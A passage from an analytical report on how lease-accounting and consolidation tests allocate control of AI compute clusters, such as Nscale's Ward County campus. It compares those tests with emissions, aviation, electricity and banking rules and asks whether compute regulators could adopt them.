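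An accountant would probably give this right little weight while Nscale is solvent, because Nscale decides how to use the property today and Microsoft can't take it over at will. For consolidation, the right resembles a right to dismiss a manager only for bankruptcy, which is protective. The FASB's loan servicer is a possible counterexample, since its power over defaults counts before anyone defaults. But the servicer's entity requires few other decisions, whereas Nscale's subsidiary has a data center to build and run.

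### Who has a lease at Ward County

Ionic Digital's revenue shows that it classifies the contract as an operating lease. It recorded $44.0 million from the campus for the first three months of 2026, when no monthly rent was due. The lease is worth about $1.95 billion, and spreading that evenly from December 2025 to January 2037 gives almost exactly $44 million a quarter. US landlords recognize revenue evenly on operating leases. The figures also show that the lease began when Nscale got the site, about eight months before monthly rent was due to start.

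Nscale should report the same lease from the customer's side, because it has a particular property to itself and decides what to build there. At the 8% discount rate used for the example cluster, its liability at the start of the lease would have been about $1.2 billion.

Microsoft's position is less certain. If the chips are for its sole use, Nscale can't profitably swap them, and Microsoft decides what they run, then Microsoft leases the chips, even though Nscale sells the arrangement as infrastructure services. Microsoft probably doesn't lease the building. The main decision about a data hall is what equipment to put in it, and that was presumably settled in the contract. To lease the hall, Microsoft would then need to operate it or have designed it, and Nscale seems to do both. The answer could change if Microsoft had the right to make Nscale replace the chips with other equipment.

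Nscale can have a lease of the building while Microsoft has a lease of the chips inside it. The chain may also include a customer of Microsoft, since a Microsoft executive said in Nscale's announcement that the infrastructure was for Microsoft's customers. If Microsoft adds the chips to its shared cloud and sells capacity to a lab, the lab probably has only a service contract. The lab would then be the only company in the chain without a lease, even though it chooses which model to train.

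Other sites split the layers differently. In North Carolina, Nscale has a ten-year contract for 40 megawatts with WhiteFiber, which owns the data center. measuredai describes the contract as a license, but it would count as a lease for accounting purposes if WhiteFiber can't move Nscale out of its space and Nscale decides how to use the space.

In West Virginia, Nscale owns the campus, and its plan with Microsoft combines several years of computing services with a long-term data center lease, according to a company announcement carried by the news agency AAP. Microsoft could therefore lease the building and buy the use of the chips as a service, the reverse of the likely result in Texas.

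The chain at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses a large campus, is at least as long. A joint venture owns the campus, and measuredai reports that the developer Crusoe sold 92.3% of it to Blue Owl's real estate arm. Oracle has a 15-year lease and supplies the chips, up to 50,000 in each of eight buildings. OpenAI gets its computing from Oracle.

### Head leases and subleases

At Ward County the likely leases cover different assets. Two companies can also lease the same asset at the same time, if one rents it from the owner and then rents it to the other. Accountants call the contract with the owner the head lease and the second contract a sublease. The company in the middle has to account for both, as a customer in the head lease and a supplier in the sublease, and it normally can't offset one against the other. In a step-in, by contrast, the new tenant replaces the old one.

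Suppose the vehicle that owns the example cluster leases all the chips to the operator for four years at $500 million a year, and the operator subleases them to the lab for the same four years at $520 million a year. The chips cost $2 billion and last six years, and the discount rate is 8%. The vehicle treats the head lease as an operating lease.

| Company | Main asset under US rules | Main asset under IFRS |
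|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The chips, $2 billion | The chips, $2 billion |
| Operator | A right to use the chips, $1.66 billion | A claim to the lab's rent, $1.72 billion |
| Lab | A right to use the chips, $1.72 billion | A right to use the chips, $1.72 billion |

The operator's results differ because it compares the sublease with the chips themselves under ASC 842, but with the four-year right to use them that it got from the head lease under IFRS 16. The sublease covers 67% of the chips' life and 86% of their value, so under ASC 842 it is an operating lease, and the operator's right to use the chips stays on its balance sheet. The sublease uses up all of the four-year right, so under IFRS 16 the operator removes that right from its balance sheet and records the rent it expects to collect.

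The assets of the three US companies would add up to almost $5.4 billion for $2 billion of chips. More importantly for a regulator, a US company may list a right to use chips on its balance sheet, but that doesn't prove it can use them. The operator in this example has given up the choice of computing jobs for the whole four years. If the sublease lasted only two years, the operator would get that choice back halfway through the head lease, but its balance sheet at the start would look the same.

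### Eight powers over a cluster

Regulators might care about many powers besides choosing which jobs the cluster runs. The table compares eight powers with the accounting tests and lists who likely holds each one at Ward County. Moving chips and selling them have separate rows because the tests treat them so differently.

| Power | Lease test | Consolidation test | Likely holder at Ward County |
|---|---|---|---|
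| Starting a training run | Counts | Ignored if the rent is fixed; may count if income depends on use | Microsoft or its customers |
| Seeing what runs | Ignored | Ignored | Microsoft or its customers |
| Cutting power or network access | Protective if limited to faults, defaults and legal orders; may count otherwise | Protective if limited in the same way; otherwise depends on the effect on the entity's results | Nscale; Ionic Digital at the substation |
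| Changing firmware | Ignored as maintenance, unless it determines what the chips can produce | Counts as maintenance, usually with little weight | Nscale, with software from Nvidia |
| Entering the building | Ignored | Ignored | Nscale |
| Moving the chips | Counts if the supplier can replace them and gain from it | Usually ignored | Nscale |
| Selling the chips | Ignored if the buyer must honor the lease | Counts, and can be decisive | Nscale's borrowing company, probably with its lenders' consent |
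| Admitting another user | Counts, because it can take benefits away from the customer | Counts if it changes the entity's income | Nscale, if Microsoft's contract allows it |

Neither the lease test nor the consolidation test depends on who can see what a server is running. A customer can control a server without telling its owner anything about the jobs, and an operator that reads every log has no control if it can't act on what it learns. This is a large omission for AI oversight, because someone has to notice a prohibited training run before anyone can stop it.

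Physical entry matters for similar reasons, because a person inside the building might steal chips, copy a model or attach equipment to the network. The lease test treats the staff who control the doors much like the staff in Deloitte's refrigerated storage example, who move the goods as the customer asks and whose access does not show who chose the goods.

Some powers belong to organizations that an accountant would have no reason to examine. The utility Texas-New Mexico Power delivers electricity to the campus. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, must approve the planned expansion to 700 megawatts, and it already pays Ionic Digital to use less power at some of Ionic's bitcoin mines when the grid is under strain. Neither needs a lease to affect whether the chips run. Nvidia writes the firmware for its chips, so a change it made could reach a cluster in which it had no financial interest.

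Accountants mostly study what each party has the right to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. A contract may forbid the operator to slow the lab's chips, but the operator's engineers may still have the passwords to do it. The accountant is right to assume that the operator will keep to the contract, since it would owe damages for breaking it. A regulator worried about sabotage, theft or a government seizing a cluster can't make the same assumption.

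Lease accounting and consolidation rules differ most in how they treat moving the lab to other machines and selling the cluster. If the vehicle sells the example cluster in the second year of a four-year lease, the lab keeps using the chips and its accounts hardly change, but the sale could affect the vehicle more than any other event. Moving the lab to other machines can prevent a lease from existing, but may not change the vehicle's income if the rent stays the same.

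### A lab that directs every job and an operator that can stop them

Suppose the lab leases the example cluster directly from the vehicle for four years at $500 million a year. The lab chooses every model and schedules every job. The operator can shut the cluster down from its control room within a minute, but the contract allows this only after a security breach, a missed payment or a legal order.

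The lab has a lease and reports a liability of $1.66 billion. The operator's power is protective, so it doesn't affect that result. This makes sense because the operator can stop the cluster from training a model but can't make it train a different one.

A government that needed to stop a dangerous run would still do better to call the operator, because the lab might object or delay and the vehicle may have no staff. The contract lets the operator stop the lab's work only for limited reasons, and an operator that acted on mere suspicion might face a large claim. A legal order is one of the permitted reasons, so the operator could comply with one without breaking the contract.

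The rent clause would determine who bears the cost of a shutdown. If rent continues, the lab pays about $1.4 million a day for idle chips. If rent stops, the vehicle loses that income, and the operator's decisions affect the vehicle's results. An accountant would then have to consider the power to stop jobs when deciding who consolidates the vehicle, even though that power is still weak evidence of who chooses the jobs.

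### A sole user with only a service contract

Now suppose the lab pays the same $500 million a year to use 50,000 of an operator's 60,000 identical chips on one site. The operator often moves the lab's work between servers to make room for other customers, and earns more by doing so. Its right to substitute chips is therefore substantive, so the lab has bought a service and reports only a running cost.

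No other customer uses a server while the lab has it. The lab also encrypts its work, including the data in the chips' memory, so the operator sees only signs such as electricity use, heat and network traffic volume. Months of steady, heavy use across thousands of connected servers might suggest a training run, but the operator couldn't tell what the model was for or what data the lab had used.

The lab has almost the same power to choose jobs as under the lease. It is also the only company that can tell a regulator what is running, yet a search for companies with leased chips would miss it. The operator can still stop the jobs, but it would not know what they were.

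A lab could use a cluster even more fully without leasing it. If the contract fixed the use in advance, as with the power plant on a fixed schedule, and the operator had designed the cluster and ran it, the lab could use every chip for a single huge training run and the contract would still be only for a service.

### Control of an asset and control of a company

"Control" in the lease standards means control over the use of a particular asset, while in the consolidation standards it means control over a company and its results. The two kinds of control often last for different periods, because a lease ends while the company that owns the asset may continue.

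At Ward County, Nscale's parent probably controls both the company that rents the site and the one that borrows to buy the chips. The tenant may well be a variable interest entity, since it needed outside guarantees to support its rent. Nvidia's guarantee exposes Nvidia to the tenant's losses, but on the published terms Nvidia doesn't run the campus, so it has no reason to consolidate the tenant. Nscale wouldn't consolidate the landlord, Ionic Digital, either. Although the campus provides 90% of Ionic Digital's revenue, Ionic Digital had no borrowings and $415.7 million in cash in June 2026, and its shareholders hold the votes.

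Microsoft's accountant could thus conclude that Microsoft controls the use of the chips, while Nscale's accountant concludes that Nscale controls the company that owns them, and both would be correct. Their job is to show investors which resources and debts belong in each company's accounts, and the power to watch a training run or switch it off usually doesn't affect that.

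## How other regulators decide who controls rented equipment

Climate, aviation, electricity and banking rules all have to assign responsibility for things that one company owns and another uses or supports. Accountants had often already given an answer, and the bodies that write these rules have differed in whether they adopt it, adapt it or decide for themselves.

### Emissions from leased equipment

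The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a partnership of businesses, governments and campaign groups that writes the most widely used rules for counting a company's emissions. It can't compel anyone to follow them, but regulators can. According to the Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting, or have proposed to adopt, an international disclosure standard that requires companies to use the Corporate Standard.

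Companies sort their emissions into scope 1, which covers what they emit directly, scope 2, which covers the electricity and heat they buy, and scope 3, which covers their suppliers, customers and investments. The emissions from running a cluster come mostly from electricity, so the question is whose scope 2 they belong in. Scope 3 figures tend to get less scrutiny, which gives a company a reason to count the emissions there instead.

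The current standard, from 2004, lets a company choose one of three ways to draw its boundary. Under the equity share approach, it counts emissions in proportion to its stake in each operation. Only 2% of companies that disclosed emissions publicly through the reporting platform CDP in 2023 used this approach, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions Phase 1 Progress Update* (2025). Under financial control, a company counts all emissions from operations whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit. Under operational control, it counts all emissions from operations where it has the authority to introduce and carry out operating policies.

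An appendix applies these approaches to leases, using the old accounting classes. A customer using financial control reports emissions from a finance lease as its own, but puts those from an operating lease in scope 3. Under operational control, it normally reports both as its own. A lab using financial control would report the example cluster's chip electricity in scope 2 with the five-year lease and in scope 3 with the four-year one, although it would run the same jobs on the same machines.

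The best worked example for computing is colocation, in which several customers keep their own servers in one company's data center. BSR's *GHG Emissions Accounting, Renewable Energy Purchases, and Zero-Carbon Reporting* (2017), a working paper for a group of these customers, found that the appendix on leases didn't apply because the contracts were generally service agreements or building leases. It identified six ways for the customers and the data center company to report the electricity in scope 2, three of which counted some of it twice. It was also possible that neither would count it.

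After consulting the World Resources Institute, one of the protocol's founders, for more than a year, BSR recommended dividing the electricity by equipment. The data center company would report the power for cooling, lighting and backup systems, and the customer would report the power for its servers. If a hall draws 130 megawatts and the servers use 100, the customer would report the emissions from 100 megawatts under scope 2, and the data center company would report the emissions from the other 30. In its sustainability report, Meta (2023) similarly treats the overhead electricity in leased data centers as outside its operational control.

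Companies had a commercial reason to settle this. When both sides counted the same electricity in scope 2, only the owner of the renewable energy certificates could call it zero-carbon, so a customer benefited less from its data center's green power. But the solution doesn't cover most AI contracts, because the working paper excluded cloud services and fully hosted systems, in which the customer doesn't bring its own machines.

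The location of emissions proved a poor guide to who controls them. GRESB, which assesses the sustainability of property portfolios, used to count emissions from tenants' areas as the landlord's scope 3 emissions, even when the landlord controlled them. In *Realigning Scope classification for landlord-controlled tenant space emissions*, Landry explains that GRESB is correcting this from 2026, partly because the old treatment weakened owners' incentives.

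### The revision of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

The protocol's working group wants the protocol to follow company accounts more closely. In its December 2025 draft, the group drops equity share and recommends financial control, redefined to cover whatever a company consolidates in its financial statements. Companies could still choose operational control. A company that used financial control should also separately list the emissions it controls only operationally, if its accounts give an incomplete picture.

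The group hasn't agreed on leased assets. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group* (2026), a set of slides for its July meeting, lays out three options:

- **Balance sheet.** Whoever has the asset on its balance sheet reports the emissions in scopes 1 and 2.
- **Right of use.** Whoever has the right to use the asset reports them there, even if the lease is too short for the balance sheet.
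- **Mixed.** Companies that choose financial control follow the balance sheet, and those that choose operational control follow the right of use.

The advantage of the balance sheet option is that finance staff have already classified the leases. Its main weakness is that it exempts short leases. The slides give the example of generators rented for a few months at a time to power a remote site, which can emit as much as generators on a long lease. One member also worried that companies could cut their reported scope 1 and 2 emissions by leasing equipment instead of owning it, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) for July.

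If Anthropic's SpaceX contract is a 180-day lease, the short-term lease exemption would keep the electricity out of Anthropic's scope 2 under the balance sheet option, while the right-of-use option would include it. With a longer US operating lease, both companies' balance sheets include an asset for the same chips, so under the balance sheet option, read literally, both would report the same electricity in scope 2.

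The European Union has already chosen a rule much like the right-of-use option. Reporting standards that the European Commission adopted on July 3, 2026 require the customer to report a leased asset's impacts as part of its own operations, because the customer uses the asset. In the Commission's example, the company that rents a factory is the one causing the pollution.

In the working group's final July poll of 49 members, 16 supported the mixed option, 14 the balance sheet and 11 the right of use. When members ranked the options in August, more put the right of use first than any other option, and more put the mixed option last, according to the GHG Protocol minutes for that meeting. A task force was to bring a final proposal to the group in the autumn. The consultation draft is now due in the second quarter of 2027 and the finished standard in the fourth quarter of 2028, about a year later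 than planned.

The group has also put off cases in which an owner, a leaseholder and an end user all have a claim to the same asset. Ward County is at least that complicated, with a chain of parties running from Ionic Digital to Microsoft's customers.

### Who operates a leased aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, needs to know who is responsible for the safety of each flight. Its guidance for inspectors (FAA, 2020) defines operational control as authority over "initiating, conducting, or terminating a flight". It also distinguishes a wet lease, in which the owner provides the whole aircraft and at least one crew member, from a dry lease, in which the customer finds its own crew.

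*Operational Control and Aircraft Leasing*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), explains that the owner in a wet lease must follow stricter rules on airports, crew rest and maintenance, and must collect a federal excise tax. A customer with operational control under a dry lease can fly under lighter rules, without the tax. Owners who want to sell charter flights cheaply therefore have a reason to call them dry leases.

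An accountant could reach the opposite conclusion about control from the same contract. Suppose a company has sole use of a particular jet for four years and decides where and when it flies, but the owner's pilots fly it. Like the politician with the limousine in Deloitte's example, the company has a lease and controls the use of the jet, because its choice of destinations determines what it gets for its money. The FAA would normally say that the owner has operational control, because the owner has to make sure that the pilots are rested and the engines are sound.

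The FAA requires evidence of who controls a leased aircraft over 12,500 pounds before it takes off. An FAA order traces the rule to 1972, when leases of large aircraft first had to identify the maintenance program and the party responsible for operational control. The parties had to carry a copy of the lease on board, and a later amendment required 48 hours' notice of the first flight. They must also file the lease with the FAA within 24 hours of signing it, according to the aviation magazine article *How Dry Leases Can Prevent Illegal Charter* (AIN, 2021). In its circular *Truth in Leasing* (2016), the FAA says it also wants customers who lease smaller aircraft to understand what operational control means, so that they don't take it on by accident.

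The FAA looks beyond the wording of a lease to decide who controls an aircraft. A trade association, NATA (2018), quotes a letter of December 28, 2017, on how the agency analyzes a supposed dry lease. The FAA considers whether the customer was free to hire an independent crew, and who is liable for the flights, maintains the aircraft and dispatches it. It also looks for signs that several parties "acted in concert" to supply an aircraft and crew as a package. Splitting a charter into one contract for the jet and another for the pilots therefore doesn't make it a dry lease if the two are supplied together. Accountants learned to read related contracts together in much the same way after Enron.

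Suppose an owner leases one jet to four unrelated companies. Each lease names the customer as the operator, but all four customers hire pilots from the owner's sister company, which also schedules and insures the flights. The FAA would have good grounds for treating the owner as an illegal charter airline. If each customer arranged its own maintenance and could choose and replace its own pilots, the FAA would probably accept the leases.

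Inspectors can check a lease against what people on the aircraft believe about who has operational control. According to Shackelford's *Why Should an Aircraft Lessee Use an Operational Control Briefing*, a law firm's article, an inspector who meets a flight will talk to the pilot and then to the passengers. Wrong answers have led to investigations of leases that were otherwise in order. The firm recommends that the pilot brief passengers at the start of the flight. This may be sensible for honest customers, but an owner could also use the briefing to coach passengers to mislead inspectors.

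Sham dry leases were still a problem in 2020, nearly fifty years after the 1972 rule. The business aviation group NBAA (2020) described the 2020 guidance as the latest step in a campaign against illegal charters. Yet AIN reported in 2021 that the FAA had no specific criteria for when a dry lease becomes an illegal wet one. A vague test makes it harder to write a contract that evades the rule, but it also leaves honest customers unsure whether they comply.

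### Who controls the output of a power plant

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity sales in the United States. Until the 1980s, it based prices mainly on sellers' costs. It now approves market prices only for a seller that, together with its affiliates, lacks market power or has adequately limited it, according to the Justice Department's court filing in *Sempra Generation v. Public Utils. Comm'n*. A company with market power could hold back output from some of its plants to raise the price of electricity from the others.

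FERC would miss part of a seller's market power if it counted only the plants the seller owns. Suppose a seller owns 1,000 megawatts in a 5,000-megawatt market and has a long-term contract that lets it decide when another company's 600-megawatt plant runs. The seller's share is 20% if FERC counts only the plants it owns, but 32% if FERC also counts the plant under contract.

Under FERC's Order No. 697, *Market-Based Rates For Wholesale Sales* (2007), a seller's capacity includes both what it owns and what it controls, because some contracts give a company rights essentially equivalent to ownership. FERC refused to presume that any particular type of contract transfers control. It chose to consider all the circumstances of each contract because companies had invented so many kinds of agreement. The consulting firm Brattle, which had urged this approach, summarized the order in *Changes to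 the FERC's Market-Based Rates Requirements* (2007).

Sellers have to make the first assessment of who controls a plant. FERC expects their filings to state whether a contract transfers control, why, and which party or parties control the plant as a result.

FERC has ruled that control does not pass to the buyer under a common type of contract in which the seller promises firm delivery on the industry's standard terms and pays damages if it fails. The ruling makes sense because such a seller owes electricity or money and doesn't generally have to run a particular plant. An accountant would probably agree, for the same reason that a lab with reserved capacity on a shared cloud has no identified asset. FERC and an accountant would also tend to agree about a plant that runs only on the customer's orders.

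Accountants and FERC are more likely to disagree when a customer takes only part of a plant's output. A customer that takes 60% falls well short of the 90% that accountants customarily require for a lease. But 60% of a very large plant can be enough to move prices, so FERC has no reason to ignore it.

A seller close to having too large a share would prefer to find that its contracts give it no control, and FERC has declined to set a bright-line test that would make this easy to check. A later rule, from 2015, requires sellers to report all long-term firm purchases that come with a long-term reservation on the transmission lines, even if they believe the contracts give them no control.

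### Entities that a bank might rescue

Bank supervisors worry that a bank may take on losses it has no duty to bear. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks sponsored investment vehicles that held long-term assets and funded them with short-term debt. When investors stopped lending to these vehicles, some banks supported them despite not owning them or having promised to help. A bank that let its vehicle fail might have frightened its own lenders.

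In October 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published its *Final guidelines on identification and management of step-in risk*. The guidelines define step-in risk as the risk that a bank supports a struggling entity when no contract requires it to, or beyond what a contract requires. Microsoft's step-in right at Ward County is different because it is a contractual right to take over a lease.

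The Basel Committee's current guidelines, *Step-in risk* (2026), tell banks to examine entities that they do not consolidate for regulatory purposes but sponsor, invest in or are otherwise exposed to. A bank's influence over an entity counts even if it is too weak to amount to control under accounting rules. Being a variable interest entity is a warning sign, because such entities often have little equity. Another sign is that investors accept an unusually low return, or a rating agency gives an unusually high rating, because they expect the bank to help. One sign can be enough, but a bank normally has to consider them together.

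If the tenant were a bank instead of a lab, the example cluster's financing vehicle, with its 3% equity and tenant's guarantee, would attract supervisors' attention even though the tenant doesn't consolidate it. Supervisors cover the guarantee under other rules because it is a contractual obligation. The step-in risk is that the tenant would pay more than it owes, perhaps to persuade the same lenders to finance its next cluster.

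The guidelines generally let banks leave out ordinary commercial companies. But a bank should consider a company that provides it with a critical service and would be slow or expensive to replace, at least if the bank is the company's only customer. A company that ran computers for a single bank could easily fit that description, regardless of whose balance sheet the computers were on.

A bank assesses its own entities, estimates what a rescue would cost in capital and cash, and reports the result to its supervisor. It can exclude a type of entity only if an enforceable law of general application prohibits such support. Contracts that say the bank won't help are not enough, because banks helped entities they had no obligation to support during the financial crisis.

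The supervisor can challenge the bank's conclusions and ask for more, but the guidelines impose no automatic capital or liquidity charge. A bank therefore faces no immediate penalty for reporting a risk honestly. The lack of an automatic charge also means the exercise achieves little if the bank is complacent and the supervisor accepts its answers.

### Adopting, adapting or rejecting the accounting answer

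| Regime | Use of the accounting answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | Adopts consolidation in its recommended approach; undecided on leases | Investors want emissions figures that match the accounts |
| FAA | Rejects it | Safety depends on who runs each flight |
| FERC | Makes its own finding, often with a similar result | A company can move prices with plants it doesn't own |
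| Basel Committee | Adapts it, by adding entities that banks don't consolidate | Banks have rescued such entities before |

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol relies most on accounting because its users want to compare emissions with sales and profits. A company's emissions total can still be useful if the company puts one generator in the wrong scope. The FAA can't tolerate that kind of error, because a flight with no responsible operator is dangerous even if the agency has classified every other flight correctly.

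A regulator that adopts an accounting test also adopts its exemptions, which accountants chose for their own reasons. They exempt short leases to save companies work on small debts, but equipment on a short lease can produce as much pollution per day as equipment on a long one. The protocol's working group noticed this only because some members compared the exempt leases with what the equipment did. One member also pointed out that companies have to track changes to the accounting standards, which a different body makes.

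The FAA, FERC and the Basel Committee all judge individual cases, and all require a written declaration from the company first. An aircraft lease has to name the responsible party, a power seller has to say who controls the plant, and a bank has to report which entities it might rescue. These declarations give the regulator something specific to check and make it harder for a company to change its story later, though they don't prove anything by themselves.

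The breadth of a test seems to depend partly on its consequences. The Basel Committee can use loose warning signs because they lead to a conversation with a supervisor. An owner whose dry lease fails the FAA's test may have been operating an airline illegally, so uncertainty about that test is much more harmful.

### Equipment that people use from a distance

An FAA inspector can question an aircraft's crew and passengers because they are on board. At the example cluster, an inspector would find technicians who can't say what the chips are computing, and the lab's engineers, who would know, could be in another country. A site visit would still show who maintains the machines and controls the doors, but the inspector would need the operator's customer records or the lab's cooperation to learn who started a job.

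An aircraft's crew can start, conduct and end a flight, so it is reasonable for the FAA to look for one responsible party. On a managed cluster, the lab starts the jobs, and the operator may be able to stop them but not start them. A rule that copied the FAA's definition of operational control word for word could give that control to both companies, or leave them arguing about which of the three powers matters most.

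One megawatt-hour is much like another, so FERC can measure market power without knowing what customers do with their electricity. A regulator of AI computing also has a harder job here, because the same hour on the same chips could go to a harmless chatbot or to a prohibited training run, and the regulator could not tell which by counting chips.

Remote users can also switch to different equipment much faster. A power plant stays where it is, and an aircraft has to fly to its next customer, but a lab with access to several clusters can send its next job to a different one without moving equipment or signing a new lease. A regulator with a copy of the lease would therefore know where the lab could run jobs, but not where it was running them that day.

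## Could compute regulators use the accounting tests?

Since 2023, US officials have written or proposed several rules that bind people because of their connection with a large computer, such as being a cloud company's customer, possessing a cluster or giving others access to one. None of these connections depends on how a company classifies a contract in its accounts, so a regulator that used the accounting tests would be adding something new.

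### Customers and cloud providers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) defines a customer as anyone who contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. It defines a provider as any US person, including a reseller, that offers basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice.

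A customer in this sense needs an account but doesn't need to control any particular machine. A lab that reserves capacity on a shared cloud and a lab that has a bare-metal server to itself are both customers, though an accountant would usually call the first arrangement a service and the second a lease. It makes sense to ignore that difference in a rule meant to reveal who is using American computers. A company that only sends questions to someone else's model through an API is probably not a customer, because it can't install its own software.

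The definition works less well for leased chips. The bureau said it covers offerings in which the consumer doesn't manage or control the underlying hardware. A lab that leases racks from a financing vehicle and hires its own operator has more control than an ordinary cloud customer, and arguably does control the hardware. The vehicle might therefore not be a cloud provider, and nobody would have to check who the lab was.

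The 2021 executive order behind the proposal mentions a foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of cloud products, but it uses the term loosely to include customers whose contracts accountants would often classify as service contracts. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's key terms lacked coherent definitions and made its scope too broad.

Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and no final rule followed. The proposal also included a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models. That requirement relied on a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked, while the identity checks relied on the 2021 order.

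### Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster

The revoked order, Executive Order 14110, had also told the Commerce Department to require companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department chose its own threshold, the order covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Based on the chip's rating in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 50,000 Nvidia B200s could perform 2.25 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, more than twice the threshold.

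In September 2024 the department proposed to implement the order by requiring quarterly reports from US companies. A company would have had to report if it had acquired, developed or come into possession of such a cluster, or planned to within six months. It would also have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations.

Several companies could have argued that these verbs did or did not describe them. In the example cluster, the financing vehicle acquired the chips, and the operator possesses them in the everyday sense, because its staff control the hall where they are kept. The lab has neither bought nor touched the chips, although a lawyer might argue that its four-year lease is a way of acquiring them. Lease accounting could have helped here, because its rules already set out when the right to use something is enough like having it. The proposal would have covered the lab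 in any case because of its largest training runs.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the September 2024 proposal never became a final rule.

### Access to computing power

The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is about access. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if the sender knows that the data center gives, or will give, restricted companies a significant volume of computing power. A company is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

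The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. According to National Law Review, 334 B200 chips exceed it. If the example cluster consisted of B200s, a customer could exceed the limit while using less than 0.7% of it. That share is far below the 90% accountants customarily use, so nearly every customer over the limit could still count as only a service customer in the accounts.

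The bureau has also reinterpreted a 2023 rule that restricts exports "for an entity" based in one of these countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the bureau now says this rule has always covered data centers where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half the computing power. The lab with 83% of an operator's common pool would be the main user under the export rule, even though it has no lease.

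Duties under the new rule can fall on companies that had no part in the original sale. If a data center starts to serve restricted companies after the chips arrive, its owner, operator or another party making the transfer needs a license. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as covering anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware. The rule can also apply when a permitted customer trains models for a restricted company. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), companies must therefore ask who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing.

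Data centers that already serve restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may face a court challenge. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, that the bill hasn't passed, and that the rule doesn't define "remote access". The rule's text doesn't cover clusters inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported.

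The US government withdrew a draft export rule for AI hardware in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the draft's top tier as covering 200,000 or more of one type of Nvidia chip deployed by a single organization in one country. That threshold would have raised an ownership question familiar to accountants. If four separate legal entities each owned 50,000 of those chips and one lab used them all, the chips would have fallen in the top tier only if the lab counted as the organization deploying them.

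### Three ways to use the accounting tests

A regulator could adopt the classification that companies report. Any company with the chips on its balance sheet, as equipment or as a right to use them, would then owe the regulatory duty. The regulator would need almost no new staff, and companies would have little extra work.

A compute regulator could borrow the accounting criteria and apply them itself. For example, it might treat a company as holding a cluster if the company directs how particular machines are used and gets most of the benefit from them. The regulator could leave out provisions that accountants included for other reasons, such as the exemption for short leases.

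The most modest option is for regulators to use the accounts only to decide whom to question. They would write to a company that disclosed a large new lease, a guarantee or an unconsolidated variable interest entity (VIE), and ask what the machines are and who uses them. Some other test would determine whether the company had any regulatory duties.

The table applies these designs to six contracts, on the assumptions that everyone follows US accounting rules, an operator runs the machines, and a regulator borrowing the criteria has dropped the exemption for short leases. The five-year contract is the finance lease at $450 million a year from the earlier example. The vehicle's contract is the four-year lease with the lab's $400 million guarantee.

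| Contract | Holder if the regulator adopts the reported classification | Holder if it borrows the criteria | Lead in the user's accounts | Who could stop a workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access to a model | The provider | The provider | Usually none | The provider; the user can only stop sending requests |
| Reservation on a shared cloud | The provider | The provider | A purchase commitment | The lab and the provider |
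| Dedicated cluster for five years | The lab | The lab | A lease liability | The lab; the operator, for reasons in the contract |
| The same cluster, cancellable on 90 days' notice | The supplier, unless the lab is reasonably certain to stay | The lab | The cost of short leases | The lab; the operator, for reasons in the contract; the supplier, by giving notice |
| Chips leased from a vehicle | The lab; without its guarantee, the vehicle too | The lab | A lease liability and a VIE note | The lab; the operator, for reasons in the contract; the vehicle after a default |
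| Sole tenancy of a campus, with a 20% stake in the landlord | The tenant for servers it owns or leases; the venture for the buildings | The tenant | A VIE note, and later a lease liability | The tenant and whoever runs its servers |

Regulators who adopted the reported classification would handle the cluster with the notice clause poorly, because the duty would move to the supplier even though the lab runs the same jobs on the same machines as under the five-year contract. Whether the duty moves also depends on how much losing the cluster would hurt the lab, so Anthropic might count as the holder of its SpaceX capacity while Google did not.

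Using the accounting tests would also let financial terms decide who controls a computing cluster. Removing the lab's guarantee from the vehicle's contract turns the finance lease into an operating lease and puts the chips on two balance sheets. Two companies would then owe the duty for one cluster. That might be tolerable for a duty to register, but it would be bad for a duty to control access, because each company could leave the work to the other.

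Borrowing the criteria avoids both problems, but the provider would still count as the holder of a shared reservation, even if a lab uses tens of thousands of the provider's chips for one training run. A rule about dangerous training would therefore work better if it applied to whoever carries out a run above a certain size, as the September 2024 proposal did. The lease criteria are more useful for duties that come with having the machines, such as registering them, securing them or reporting their sale.

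A regulator applying the criteria would have to read contracts, which are confidential and can run to hundreds of pages. It could avoid much of that work by presuming that a customer with sole use of a cluster controls it unless the customer proves otherwise. The lease standards use a similar presumption for substitution rights. The customer is better placed to do the work because it usually has the contract and can hire accountants.

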